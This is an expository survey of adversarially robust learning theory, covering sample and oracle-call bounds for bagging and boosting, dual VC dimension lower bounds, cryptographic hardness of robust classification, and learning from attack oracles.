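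Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5 per cent, against 55.4 per cent for a leading method of the time that used only the labelled images. The final training stage has to be robust, as ordinary self-training on the same images gave 0 per cent accuracy under attack. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 images and gained 4 to 10 percentage points over training on the 73,000 labelled ones alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95 per cent of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

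*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) gives a distribution-free version of the theory. The number of labels needed depends on VC_U, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of labels while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension d, and it can be zero when d is infinite. For halfspaces through the centre of a ball of radius 1, with an attacker who can move inputs by a distance γ, VC_U is about 1/γ². When γ = 0.1, it is about 100, even in a million dimensions.

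In the realizable setting, their learner works as follows:

1. For each classifier in the class, mark as undefined every input x where it changes its label somewhere in U(x). An undefined value counts as an error.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier with ordinary error at most ε/3 from these partly undefined functions. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes order VC_U/ε labels.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with this classifier, which need not be robust.
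4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the newly labelled data.

At most a fraction ε/3 of the new labels are wrong, so the best member of the class has a robust error of at most ε/3 on the relabelled data. The learner in step 4 may add another ε/3, and switching back to the true labels may add ε/3 more, for a total of at most ε.

Step 4 determines the number of unlabelled inputs, so a robust learner that needs fewer examples directly reduces it. In 2022, the best general bound was of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner reduces it to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best member's robust error on the relabelled data is only ε/3.

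Proper learners can still fail when they are given unlabelled data as well. In the class where they fail, every training label is +1, so an input is just as informative without its label. The guarantee is also weaker in the agnostic setting. If the best member of the class has a robust error of 10 per cent, order VC_U/ε² labels guarantee only a robust error of about 30 per cent. For some classes, no learner with a number of labels proportional to VC_U can guarantee much less than 15 per cent. The smallest achievable multiple of the best member's error, between 1.5 and 3, was still unknown when the paper appeared.

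The table lists the sample sizes without constants or the dependence on δ. The rows for a particular distribution also omit the dependence on ε.

| Setting | Definition of robust error | Examples for accuracy | Examples for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, constant change per coordinate | Original label | 1 | Between √n/log n and √n |
| The same, with unlabelled data | Original label | 1 | 1 labelled and √n unlabelled |
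| Noisy patterns of +1 and −1, changes smaller than 1 | Original label | 1 | 1, if the classifier rounds its inputs |
| Any class of VC dimension d, any distribution, realizable | Original label | d/ε | d/ε |
| The same, with unlabelled data | Original label | d/ε | VC_U/ε labelled (up to logarithms) and d/ε unlabelled |
| Conjunctions on n uniformly random bits, b flips | Own label | n | Almost 4^b or more |
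| Halfspaces, Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, changes of a fraction ρ of an input's typical length | Own label | n | At least exponential in ρ²n |
| Any non-trivial class on n bits, any distribution, one flip | Own label | d/ε | More than any polynomial in n |

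## How many training runs the vote needs

A vote over robust ERMs needs about as many examples as ordinary learning, but it can need far more training runs. The full vote, over every possible resample of the training set, takes too many runs to be practical. A random selection of resamples can replace it, and the number needed depends on the dual VC dimension d*. Montasser also proved that for some classes, no learner can succeed with fewer than d* runs if it has to treat robust ERM as a black box.

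### Approximating the full vote at every point

Suppose that fewer than a quarter of the classifiers in the full vote are wrong at a point z. A vote over N of them, picked at random, is wrong at z only if at least half of those picked are wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most e^(−N/8), which is below 1 per cent for N = 37.

Because the attacker picks z after the draw, the selection has to be good at every point at once. If the inputs are strings of 100 bits, we can add up the failure probabilities of all 2^100 strings, and 592 voters bring the total below 1 per cent. For 32 by 32 colour images, which take 24,576 bits each, the same calculation gives about 136,000 voters. If there are infinitely many inputs, it gives no bound.

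*Sample compression schemes for VC classes* uses uniform convergence over the dual class to avoid counting inputs. Each input splits the sampled classifiers into those that output +1 and those that output −1, and inputs that produce the same split count as one. With N ≥ d* sampled classifiers, there are at most (eN/d*)^d* different splits, however many inputs there are. The rest follows the classical argument for ERM, which shows that order d* + log(1/δ) voters are enough.

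A random selection of voters reliably matches the full vote only when the full vote has a clear majority. If the voters split 51 to 49, the selection could easily give the opposite result. Both 2026 proofs therefore count an example as a failure if some perturbation fools a quarter of the voters. This makes the constants in the sample bounds larger but doesn't change the order of the bounds.

Montasser's bagging needs order d* + log(1/δ) runs in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri approximate a separate vote for each initial portion of the training set, and each vote needs order d* + log(m/δ) runs. With 35,000 examples, there are about 26,000 such portions. Their method still needs far fewer runs than the 2019 boosting learner, which makes order m^d calls to robust ERM, or about 10^45 for d = 10.

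### Two runs are too few when d* is 3

Montasser's lower bound shows that for every d and every number of examples m, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner making fewer than d* calls to robust ERM fails. Some member of the class has zero robust error, but the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. The learner may be improper, use unlimited computation and choose the data for each call. It knows the perturbation sets and a finite collection of classes that includes the right one, but must identify that class from the training examples and the calls.

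The smallest case has d = 1 and d* = 3. The class consists of K classifiers, h₁ to h_K. Each point is written as (b, J), where b is +1 or −1 and J is either empty or contains the number of one classifier. Every classifier labels (b, J) as b, except the one listed in J, if any, which labels it −b. For example, h₄ labels (+1, {4}) as −1, and all the others label it +1.

At any point, at most one classifier disagrees with the rest. The VC dimension is therefore 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require four classifiers that split two against two at each point. Any three classifiers produce all eight patterns of labels, since three classifiers always either agree or split two to one. Four classifiers cannot produce the patterns that split them two against two, so d* = 3.

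Suppose the learner has made two calls and received h_i and h_j, and the target is another member of the class. Two points then cause trouble:

| Classifier | Label of (+1, {i}) | Label of (−1, {j}) |
|---|---|---|
| h_i | −1 | −1 |
| h_j | +1 | +1 |
| Target | +1 | −1 |

Each returned classifier gives the same label to both points, while the target gives them different labels. A vote between h_i and h_j is tied at both. Any third classifier breaks the ties correctly, because it agrees with the target on these two points. A vote over three different classifiers gives the label b at every point (b, J), since at most one of the three gives a different label there.

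For larger d, J can contain up to B = 2^d − 1 classifiers, and d* is 2B + 1. Given any 2B returned classifiers, we can put half of them in the J of a point with b = +1 and the other half in the J of a point with b = −1. Every returned classifier then gives both points the same label, although the target labels them differently. With 2B + 1 different classifiers, no such pair exists, because at most B of them are wrong at any point and the majority is right. When d = 10, such a pair exists for any 2,046 returned classifiers.

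### Turning the pair into robust error

A learner that could read a point's name would output b, so Montasser hides the names. The inputs come in many blocks, and each block contains one copy of every point, scrambled by its own random permutation. Different permutations give the different classes in the collection. When d = 1, the learner can evaluate h_i and h_j on a whole block and find the two inputs that h_i labels −1 and h_j labels +1, but it cannot tell which is (+1, {i}) and which is (−1, {j}).

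The training examples must not reveal the target either. Each example comes from a block, a label y and a set A of classifiers, all chosen at random. A never contains the target, and for d = 1 it contains each other classifier with probability 2,999/3,000. The input x is an extra point that every classifier labels +1, and U(x) consists of the points (y, J) in the chosen block for which J lies inside A. A classifier makes a robust error on the example exactly when it belongs to A, so the target never makes one.

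Every other classifier has a robust error of nearly 100 per cent, but in a large enough class, many of them will fit the training set by chance. Montasser sets the class size K to 3,000^(m+1), which is about 10^38 for ten examples. On average, about 3,000 classifiers besides the target fit all m examples, and each classifier that fits is equally likely to be the target. The chance that either of two calls returns the target is less than one in a thousand.

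There are so many blocks that a new example almost certainly comes from one the learner has not seen in training, and A almost certainly contains both i and j. The attacker can therefore present (+1, {i}) if y = +1 and (−1, {j}) if y = −1. Call these inputs u and v, in an order that does not depend on which is which. The label y and the identity of u give four equally likely cases. In two of them the attacker presents u, once with correct label +1 and once with −1, so whatever the learner's classifier outputs at u is wrong in one of the two. The same holds for v. Any classifier therefore has an error rate of one half, including a vote or any other combination of h_i and h_j.

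Robust ERM may break ties in a way that depends on the hidden permutations, so the numbers i and j could carry information about them. But two answers from K possibilities carry only a limited amount, and Montasser uses enough blocks (nearly 90 million for ten examples) to make the average information per block negligible. The expected robust error therefore stays above 49 per cent. Since robust error cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/5 at least 36 per cent of the time.

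The class grows with m, so a learner given one fixed class of this kind would succeed with enough data. But no sample size that depends only on d, ε and δ can make up for the missing calls.

### Why three runs are enough without an attacker

In ordinary learning, the number of runs need not depend on d*. In 2023, Kasper Green Larsen showed that bagging with order log n runs of ERM, where n is the number of examples, reaches the optimal rate. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues showed that three runs achieve the optimal rate for the expected error, which a single run cannot guarantee. They conjectured that three runs also achieve the optimal guarantee with high probability, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved this in June 2026.

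Three training runs are enough when there is no attacker, because any two of the classifiers are both wrong with only small probability. This reasoning fails against an attacker, who needs only one point in the perturbation set U(x) where two classifiers are both wrong. Nearly every perturbation set can contain such a point even when these points have almost no total probability.

In Montasser's class for d = 2, for example, J can contain up to three classifiers, and d* is 7. If the vote is over any three classifiers h_i, h_j and h_k other than the target, the attacker can usually present (y, {i, j}), where two of the three are wrong, so the vote's robust error is above 99.9 per cent. A vote over seven different classifiers would have zero robust error.

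### What this means for a training budget

In the worst case, adding 1 to the VC dimension d roughly doubles the number of runs. The number of runs is of the same order as d*, up to a constant factor in the upper bound, and the worst-case d* is 2,047 for d = 10 and 2,097,151 for d = 20. For halfspaces, d* is no larger than d. Chase and colleagues prove that d* is at most 2d + 1 for extremal classes, a family with a special combinatorial structure.

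The number of possible inputs also limits d*. Producing every pattern of labels on d* classifiers takes 2^d* different inputs, so a class on strings of 100 bits can have a d* of at most 100, whatever its VC dimension. For the colour images the limit is 24,576, so d* cannot reach the value for d = 20 there.

A large d* doesn't always mean the vote needs many runs. Halfspaces on these images have d* = 3,072, yet a single run of robust ERM is enough because their robust loss class is simple. The lower bound holds for particular classes, and a designer may find that a much smaller vote has low robust error on held-out examples.

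### Parallel runs and sequential rounds

Once the training set is fixed, the runs in bagging are independent. If each takes a day, 2,047 runs take more than five years on one machine but a day on 2,047 machines.

Boosting can't be sped up in this way, because the weights in each round depend on which points the earlier classifiers got wrong. The standard method, AdaBoost, makes one call per round to a weak learner, a training procedure that is only guaranteed to beat random guessing by some margin γ, and takes order (ln m)/γ² rounds. In *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, Karbasi and Larsen (2023) proved that cutting the number of rounds well below (ln m)/γ can require exponentially many calls per round.

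*Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) then almost completely settled the trade-off between rounds and calls per round. To cut AdaBoost's rounds by a factor of R, the number of calls per round must be exponential in dR. Ignoring constants, halving the rounds for d = 10 would take about e^20, or 485 million, calls per round.

This limit does not apply to bagging in the realizable setting, because robust ERM fits its training examples perfectly, which is far more than a weak learner guarantees. In the agnostic setting, Montasser's learner boosts the bagging algorithm, so it needs on the order of log n sequential rounds, each with on the order of d* parallel training runs.

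### Learners that know the class

The lower bound does not apply to a learner that can use the structure of the class. In Montasser's construction, a learner that knew the permutations could label every point (b, J) as b and get zero robust error without any calls or examples. Someone who trains networks of a known architecture also has more than black-box access, and the theorem does not bound the number of runs they need.

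Relying on a black box can do as much harm in online learning, where the learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct answer after each. A learner with full knowledge of the class can make at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the usual measure of complexity in this setting. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) proves that a learner with access only through ERM can be forced to make on the order of 2^L mistakes.

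For sample compression, knowing the class removes the dependence on d*. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that if some member of a class fits a labelled data set, then on the order of d² log² d examples from the set, plus a few extra bits, are enough to specify a weighted vote that fits the whole set. Their method puts the class in a fixed order. Some of the chosen examples divide the classifiers into groups whose members all label those examples the same way, and the first classifier in each group gets a vote. The remaining examples determine the weights.

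This result applies to ordinary labels. It keeps the description of the vote short, but the vote itself can still take a lot of computation. If the description uses k examples, the vote can have up to (k + 1)^d members. For d = 10, that is about 10^30, ignoring constants, compared with 2,047 for the worst case of d*.

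## The computing cost of finding a robust classifier

Counting runs of robust ERM ignores how long each run takes, which depends on the hypothesis class and the perturbation sets. For halfspaces, robust ERM has fast algorithms when some halfspace fits the data robustly. For some other tasks, a few thousand examples are enough to determine a robust classifier, but finding it quickly would require breaking standard cryptography.

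### The search inside each training step

Even adversarial training, the usual approximation to robust ERM, takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinary training step makes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to work out how to change the parameters. Adversarial training also needs a forward and backward pass for each step of the search for a perturbation, to work out how to change the input. With K search steps, each update takes K + 1 pairs of passes instead of one. If K is 10, a network that would normally train in a day takes eleven days. Training 2,047 such networks (the worst-case d* for d = 10) to vote takes as much computation as 22,517 ordinary training runs.

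To run robust ERM exactly, the learner has to find the worst perturbation of each training example, and the difficulty depends on the classifier. For a halfspace, a simple formula gives the worst norm-bounded perturbation, so the search takes very little computation. The search is harder if the classifier checks whether a quadratic function of the input is positive and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to γ. Finding the worst perturbation then requires maximising a quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard in general. In 2019, Pranjal Awasthi, Abhratanil Dutta and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proved that robust ERM for these classifiers is intractable unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust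 Halfspaces with Noise* that polynomial classifiers of any fixed degree are efficiently learnable in the realizable setting when there is no attacker.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows how to learn a robust classifier in the realizable setting by using a good ordinary training procedure as a black box. The method runs one boosting loop inside another.

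The inner loop is a substitute for robust ERM. It replaces each example with all its permitted versions, boosts the ordinary learner on this inflated set, and outputs a majority vote over about d* of the resulting classifiers, chosen at random. If the inflated set has M points, 112 ln M rounds of boosting are enough for the vote to label all of them correctly, and therefore to make no robust errors on the original examples.

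The outer loop adapts the 2019 boosting learner by replacing robust ERM with the inner loop. In each round, it draws points from the inflated training set according to their current weights, traces each one back to the training example it came from, and runs the inner loop on those examples. The 2019 compression argument then gives a sample bound that doesn't depend on the number of perturbations.

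If each input has at most k permitted versions, the total number of calls to the ordinary learner is of order (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ). The sample bound is of order d·d*²/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d and d* now describe the classifiers that the ordinary learner can output.

For strings of 100 bits with up to five flips, k is 79,375,496 and ln k is about 18.2. With 10,000 training examples, 1,000 of which the outer loop passes to the inner loop in each round, the inner loop takes 2,811 rounds and the outer loop 3,069. This makes about 8.6 million calls to the ordinary learner. If that learner succeeds only two times in three, the expected total rises to about 13 million.

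Most of this comes from the constant 112. With no attacker (k = 1), the same formulas give about 800,000 calls before any repeats, so allowing 79 million versions multiplies the number of calls by only about 11. Without the constants, (ln m + ln k)² is about 750. The number of calls in the earlier method of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour was proportional to k log² k, which is about 26 billion.

No method with only black-box access can avoid the logarithm altogether. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some perturbation sets, a reduction needs at least

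log k / log(2/ε)

calls to an ordinary learner with error ε. Their proof uses a chain of classifiers that ends at the target. The first classifier in the chain is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of each relevant perturbation set, and each later one corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of the remaining errors. The ordinary learner returns the earliest classifier in the chain whose error on the supplied data is at most ε. The reduction doesn't know where the remaining errors are, so whatever data it supplies, there is at least an even chance that the call advances by no more than one place. If T calls each advance by one place, about k(ε/2)^T wrong points remain in each perturbation set. While this number is at least 1, the attacker still has a point whose correct label the reduction can only guess.

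With ε = 1/3, which is all the boosting method requires, and k = 79,375,496, the lower bound is 11 calls, far below the upper bound of 13 million. Both bounds grow with log k, but the lower bound is linear in log k and the upper bound is quadratic. The lower bound relies on specially built perturbation sets, so bit flips might need even fewer than 11 calls.

Storage is a bigger obstacle than the number of calls. The inflated training set contains 794 billion strings, which take up about 10 terabytes. For the colour images, which have 17^3072 versions each, no computer could store even one perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the stored set with a procedure that draws points from U(x) according to their boosting weights. The weights are highest on points that most of the earlier classifiers got wrong, so drawing these points is much like searching for attacks.

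Montasser notes that the 2026 bagging theorem improves on earlier reductions that implement robust ERM. Replacing the outer loop here with bagging lowers the sample bound to order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and allows the inner loop's runs to happen in parallel.

### Halfspaces with clean and noisy labels

If some halfspace makes no robust errors on the training set, the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for convex problems, can find one without listing the perturbations. The method applies because the weight vectors that make no robust errors form a convex set, as the average of any two also makes none. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains these solutions and tests the weight vector w at its centre. If w makes a robust error on an example with label y, there is a witness z with y(w·z) ≤ 0. Every solution w′ has y(w′·z) > 0, so the witness rules out at least half of the ellipsoid,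 and the search continues in a smaller one. The number of tests is at most of order n²b, where n is the number of coordinates and b is the number of bits needed to write down the examples, perturbations and solutions.

Each test has to find a witness if there is one. Montasser and colleagues show that this can be done efficiently whenever U(x) has an efficient separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating it from U(x). If U(x) is not convex, a separation oracle for its convex hull is enough, because a halfspace that classifies every point in U(x) correctly also classifies every weighted average of those points correctly. An approximate separation oracle is also necessary, in the sense that any efficient way to compute a halfspace's robust loss can be turned into one.

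Wrong labels make the problem harder, because there may no longer be any halfspace that fits the training set. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for random label noise, where each label is reversed independently with probability η < 1/2. It covers perturbations of size up to γ in any of the usual ℓ_p norms, and works by minimising a convex loss. For an example with margin s, the loss is

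- (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ
- λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ

where λ is slightly larger than η.

To see why this helps, let η be 10 per cent and take λ = 0.1 for simplicity. If a classifier has a margin of 3γ on a correctly labelled input, its loss is −0.2; if noise reverses the label, the margin becomes −3γ and the loss is 3.6. The average is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.18. At a margin of 5γ, the two losses are −0.4 and 5.4, and the average is again 0.18. The common hinge loss, which equals 1 − s/γ up to γ and zero beyond it, would average 0.4 at 3γ and 0.6 at 5γ. It would penalise the classifier for being right by a wide margin, because a wider margin increases the loss when a label is reversed.

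The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η). If the target halfspace resists perturbations of size γ, the algorithm finds a halfspace whose robust error against the noisy labels is at most η + ε for perturbations of size γ/2. According to the paper, γ/2 can be raised to cγ for any fixed c < 1.

If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, even ordinary learning of halfspaces is intractable in general. Efficient agnostic algorithms therefore need an assumption about the inputs. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) assumes that they come from a family of thin-tailed distributions that includes Gaussians. The best ordinary algorithm for this problem fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This classifier can be accurate without being robust. For example, if the polynomial is the product of 100 Gaussian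 coordinates, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one coordinate is within 0.01 of zero, and an attacker can change the output by moving that coordinate across zero.

Their algorithm adds three steps to this approach. It fits the polynomial under a constraint that limits how often random noise changes the output, then converts the polynomial into a classifier using up to four thresholds in different regions of the input space. Finally, it changes the label of any input where random noise would usually produce the opposite label. If the best halfspace has ordinary error opt, the final classifier has robust error at most opt + O(r + ε) against perturbations of length r.

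The algorithm's running time is about n^(1/ε²), where n is the number of coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known ordinary algorithm takes about as long, so robustness adds little to the known running time in this setting. However, the running time is polynomial in n only when ε is fixed. For a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^349, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest at that size.

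### A robust classifier hidden in a few directions

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives four possible explanations for why trained classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper shows that the computational explanation is possible by constructing tasks where a simple linear classifier is accurate and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can find a robust one.

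The first task uses distributions that are hard to tell apart by their averages. Suppose a number in one class is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other class, it is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. In both classes, the number has mean 0, its square has mean 1 and its cube has mean 0, as for a standard Gaussian. But the possible values are well separated, so anyone can tell the class from the number, even after a small change. With 10 values for one class and 11 for the other, the averages match the Gaussian's up to the 19th power.

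The task hides such numbers, slightly blurred, in a few secret directions of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian. Someone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by checking which set of values most of its hidden coordinates lie near. An attacker has to move many of these coordinates to change the answer. Robust ERM over all the candidate sets of directions needs only on the order of n examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

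The hardness proof applies to statistical query algorithms, which query the average of some function over the data distribution, receive an answer with a small error, and never access individual examples. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, fit this description. For all but a tiny fraction of the possible secret directions, the answer to any one query is almost the same as it would be for pure Gaussian noise. Bubeck and colleagues prove that finding a robust classifier takes exponentially many queries, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

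So far, the task is just as hard without an attacker. Adding one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, makes ordinary learning easy because a linear classifier can read the label from it. An attacker who can move an input by more than ρ can make this coordinate useless, which leaves the learner with the original problem.

This result needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues report that the only known problems where such algorithms avoid an exponential statistical query bound involve solving linear equations over finite fields, which this task doesn't resemble. A more serious limitation is that the data are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their explanation is whether a similar result can be proved for natural distributions.

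### Hiding the classifier behind a secret key

Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier for the second task in that paper. The task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. One class contains the generator's outputs and the other contains random strings. As before, an extra coordinate reveals the label until the attacker changes it.

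A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. In a toy version with 50-bit seeds and 100-bit outputs, at most 1.7 per cent of all strings lie within ten flips of an output. A classifier that checks whether a string is within five flips of an output therefore resists five flips on every output and on at least 98.3 per cent of random strings. The task uses a generator with a trapdoor, the prime factors of a large number, which makes such a check fast for anyone who knows them. Recognising an output without the factors is as hard as a standard problem about square numbers in modular arithmetic.

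Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found a gap in this argument, which the published version acknowledges. The trapdoor lets the classifier recognise an unaltered output, but it may not work once the attacker has flipped some bits. The classifier could try undoing every possible set of flips, but for up to five flips in 100 bits that would take 79,375,496 attempts, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of flips.

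The repair is to wrap each string in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the original after many bits have changed. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, use such codes in tasks based on weaker assumptions. In one of them, a secret key selects a function F from a pseudorandom family, whose values no efficient algorithm can predict without the key. The examples are:

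- class 0: the bit 0, followed by an encoding of (x, F(x))
- class 1: the bit 1, followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − F(x))

An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. If the attacker always sets this bit to 0, the learner has to predict F. Someone with the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and compare it with F(x), which works even if the attacker flips an eighth of the encoded bits. This assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. These are called one-way functions, and almost all modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

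Suppose F is replaced by a function that is hard to compute on average, with no secret key that makes it easier. A robust classifier still exists mathematically, but no efficient program can compute it. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because a randomly chosen function is hard enough.

A third construction addresses the objection that the learner doesn't know enough about the data. The strings in one class satisfy a fixed set of parity equations, each of which requires certain bits to contain an even number of ones. The other class consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. From clean examples, a learner can work out the equations and generate new examples of both classes. But if the attacker flips a few bits at random, telling the classes apart becomes the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard. An efficient robust classifier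 exists, but it requires knowing a hidden set of equations that each involve few bits, so that a small number of flips leaves most of them intact. This classifier tolerates about √m flips in a string of m bits, which makes it less robust than the classifier with the secret key.

### What a hard task would give cryptographers

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a robust classifier exists for some task, and one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. When this attacker is applied to examples of both classes, the two resulting distributions are very different, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, yet no efficient algorithm can. A standard theorem shows how to build a one-way function from any such pair of distributions. With some further properties, the task would also give a form of public-key encryption, in which the attacker's program encrypts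 a message and the robust classifier decrypts it. Those properties include a supply of fresh examples and a way to generate the task together with its robust classifier, and a natural task may offer neither.

They conclude that natural tasks are probably not hard in this way, since it would be surprising if classifying photographs led to new cryptography. On this view, whenever a robust classifier exists for such a task, there is also an efficient algorithm for learning one, but nobody has found that algorithm yet.

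This is an argument from plausibility. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so finding another would not contradict anything. The converse also requires a single attacker that defeats all efficient learners. If every learner can be defeated, but each by a different attacker, the authors do not know how to obtain a one-way function. Photographs could therefore be hard to classify robustly in this weaker sense without being useful to cryptographers.

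The hardness results also give only weak evidence that robust classifiers for photographs are hard to find. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to construct tasks that are hard to learn even without an attacker, yet people train accurate classifiers for many real tasks.

Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task with a classifier that has adversarial examples, but attackers with limited computing power are much less likely to find them than attackers with unlimited computing power. Robust error counts an adversarial example whether or not anyone could find it, so it can overstate how vulnerable this classifier is to the attackers it actually faces.

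### Why a faster vote would not help

Bagging needs about d* runs of robust ERM and little other computation. Montasser concludes that if a class and its perturbation sets have an efficient algorithm for robust ERM, robust learning is efficient in the realizable setting. The same holds in the agnostic setting if there is also an efficient way to compute the robust loss of each classifier. (Efficiency here takes the number of runs as given, and d* can be exponential in d.)

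The task with the secret key doesn't need the vote. If the key has 128 bits, the class has 2^128 members, one for each key. By the classical argument for finite classes, with 99 per cent confidence, any member that makes no robust errors on about 9,300 examples has a robust error of at most 1 per cent. A single run of robust ERM would therefore solve the problem, but if that run were efficient, it would break the pseudorandom function. Trying every key, at a trillion per second, would take about 10^19 years.

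This is consistent with the reduction to ordinary learners, even though ordinary learning is easy in this task and the reduction needs relatively few calls. The reduction runs the ordinary learner on altered examples, including ones where the attacker has set the first bit to 0. A learner that reads the first bit is useless on those examples. The reduction requires a learner that succeeds on every distribution that some member of the class fits, and no efficient learner does this for the class of secret-key classifiers. A company with an accurate classifier for clean data therefore doesn't necessarily have the kind of learner that the reduction needs.

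## What the learner must know about the attacker's options

Robust ERM needs the set U(x) for each training example in order to count robust errors. In the basic model, the learner knows the whole map U, which gives the permitted versions of every possible input. Real designers may know much less. For example, a sensible choice of U(x) is all images that a person cannot tell apart from the original, but nobody can write that set down as a formula, and a designer may have only a program that searches for attacks. What the learner knows about U affects how many examples it needs, and sometimes whether it can learn at all.

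### Learning with only an attack procedure

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that has no description of the perturbation set U and can only query an attack procedure. Given a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y), a perfect attack oracle either returns an allowed perturbation of x that f misclassifies or certifies that none exists. A designer worried about several kinds of attack can build one oracle for each and call them in turn.

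The simplest learner in the paper, CycleRobust, feeds the witnesses to an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake:

1. Go through the training examples in order, asking the oracle about the current classifier on each one.
2. If the oracle returns a witness z for an example with label y, give (z, y) to the online learner and carry on with the updated classifier.
3. Repeat until a full pass produces no witnesses.

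Every witness is a mistake by the online learner, so the Littlestone dimension L limits the number of witnesses. L is defined using complete binary trees in which each branching point has an input and two branches below it, labelled +1 and −1. It is the depth of the deepest such tree where, for every path from top to bottom, some member of the class gives all the labels along that path. An opponent can force L mistakes by walking down this tree and declaring each of the learner's predictions wrong. The best online learner makes at most L mistakes if some member of the class fits all the data.

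For a class of 1,024 thresholds on a line, L is 10. The tree is a binary search that starts in the middle and halves the remaining thresholds at each step. It cannot be deeper because each of the 2^L paths needs its own classifier. If the threshold can be any real number, the halving can continue forever, so L is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

With L = 10 and 10,000 training examples, CycleRobust finds at most ten witnesses. It therefore finishes within eleven passes, or 110,000 queries, and its final classifier has no robust errors on the training set. Removing an example that never produced a witness would not change the output, so the classifier depends on at most ten examples. A compression argument then gives a sample bound of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε.

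Since L can be far larger than the VC dimension d, Montasser and colleagues also gave a method whose sample bound does not involve L. It runs the 2019 boosting learner with CycleRobust in place of robust ERM. About d·d*² examples are enough, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε and δ, but the number of queries is L times a factor exponential in d²d*². They asked whether this factor could be made polynomial, and in 2026 Montasser showed that replacing boosting with bagging makes it polynomial in d and d*.

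These guarantees are for the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, a simple method achieves about twice the robust error of the best predictor in the class. Matching that predictor's error took a number of queries exponential in the number of examples.

### When queries are not enough

The number of queries a learner needs depends on L. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class, some perturbation sets require at least on the order of log log L queries, and that for thresholds, some require at least on the order of L. A class with infinite L is therefore not robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle if U can be any perturbation set.

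In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner use a small example to show why the learner must know about the attacker's options. In a slightly adapted version, all the data lie at two points, −3 with label +1 and 3 with label −1. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 up to a threshold t and −1 beyond it. The attacker can move the left point right as far as s, a number hidden from the learner, and the right point left to any position above s. Only the classifier with t = s is robust at both points, and every other classifier in the class has a robust error of at least 50 per cent.

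If the learner asks the oracle about the left point, it gets a witness when t is below s and a certificate otherwise. The witness may lie only just above t and so add almost nothing. When s is one of 1,024 known values, the learner can find it in ten queries by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. When s can be any real number between −3 and 3, no fixed number of queries is guaranteed to be enough. More training examples would not help, because the learner already knows the whole data distribution.

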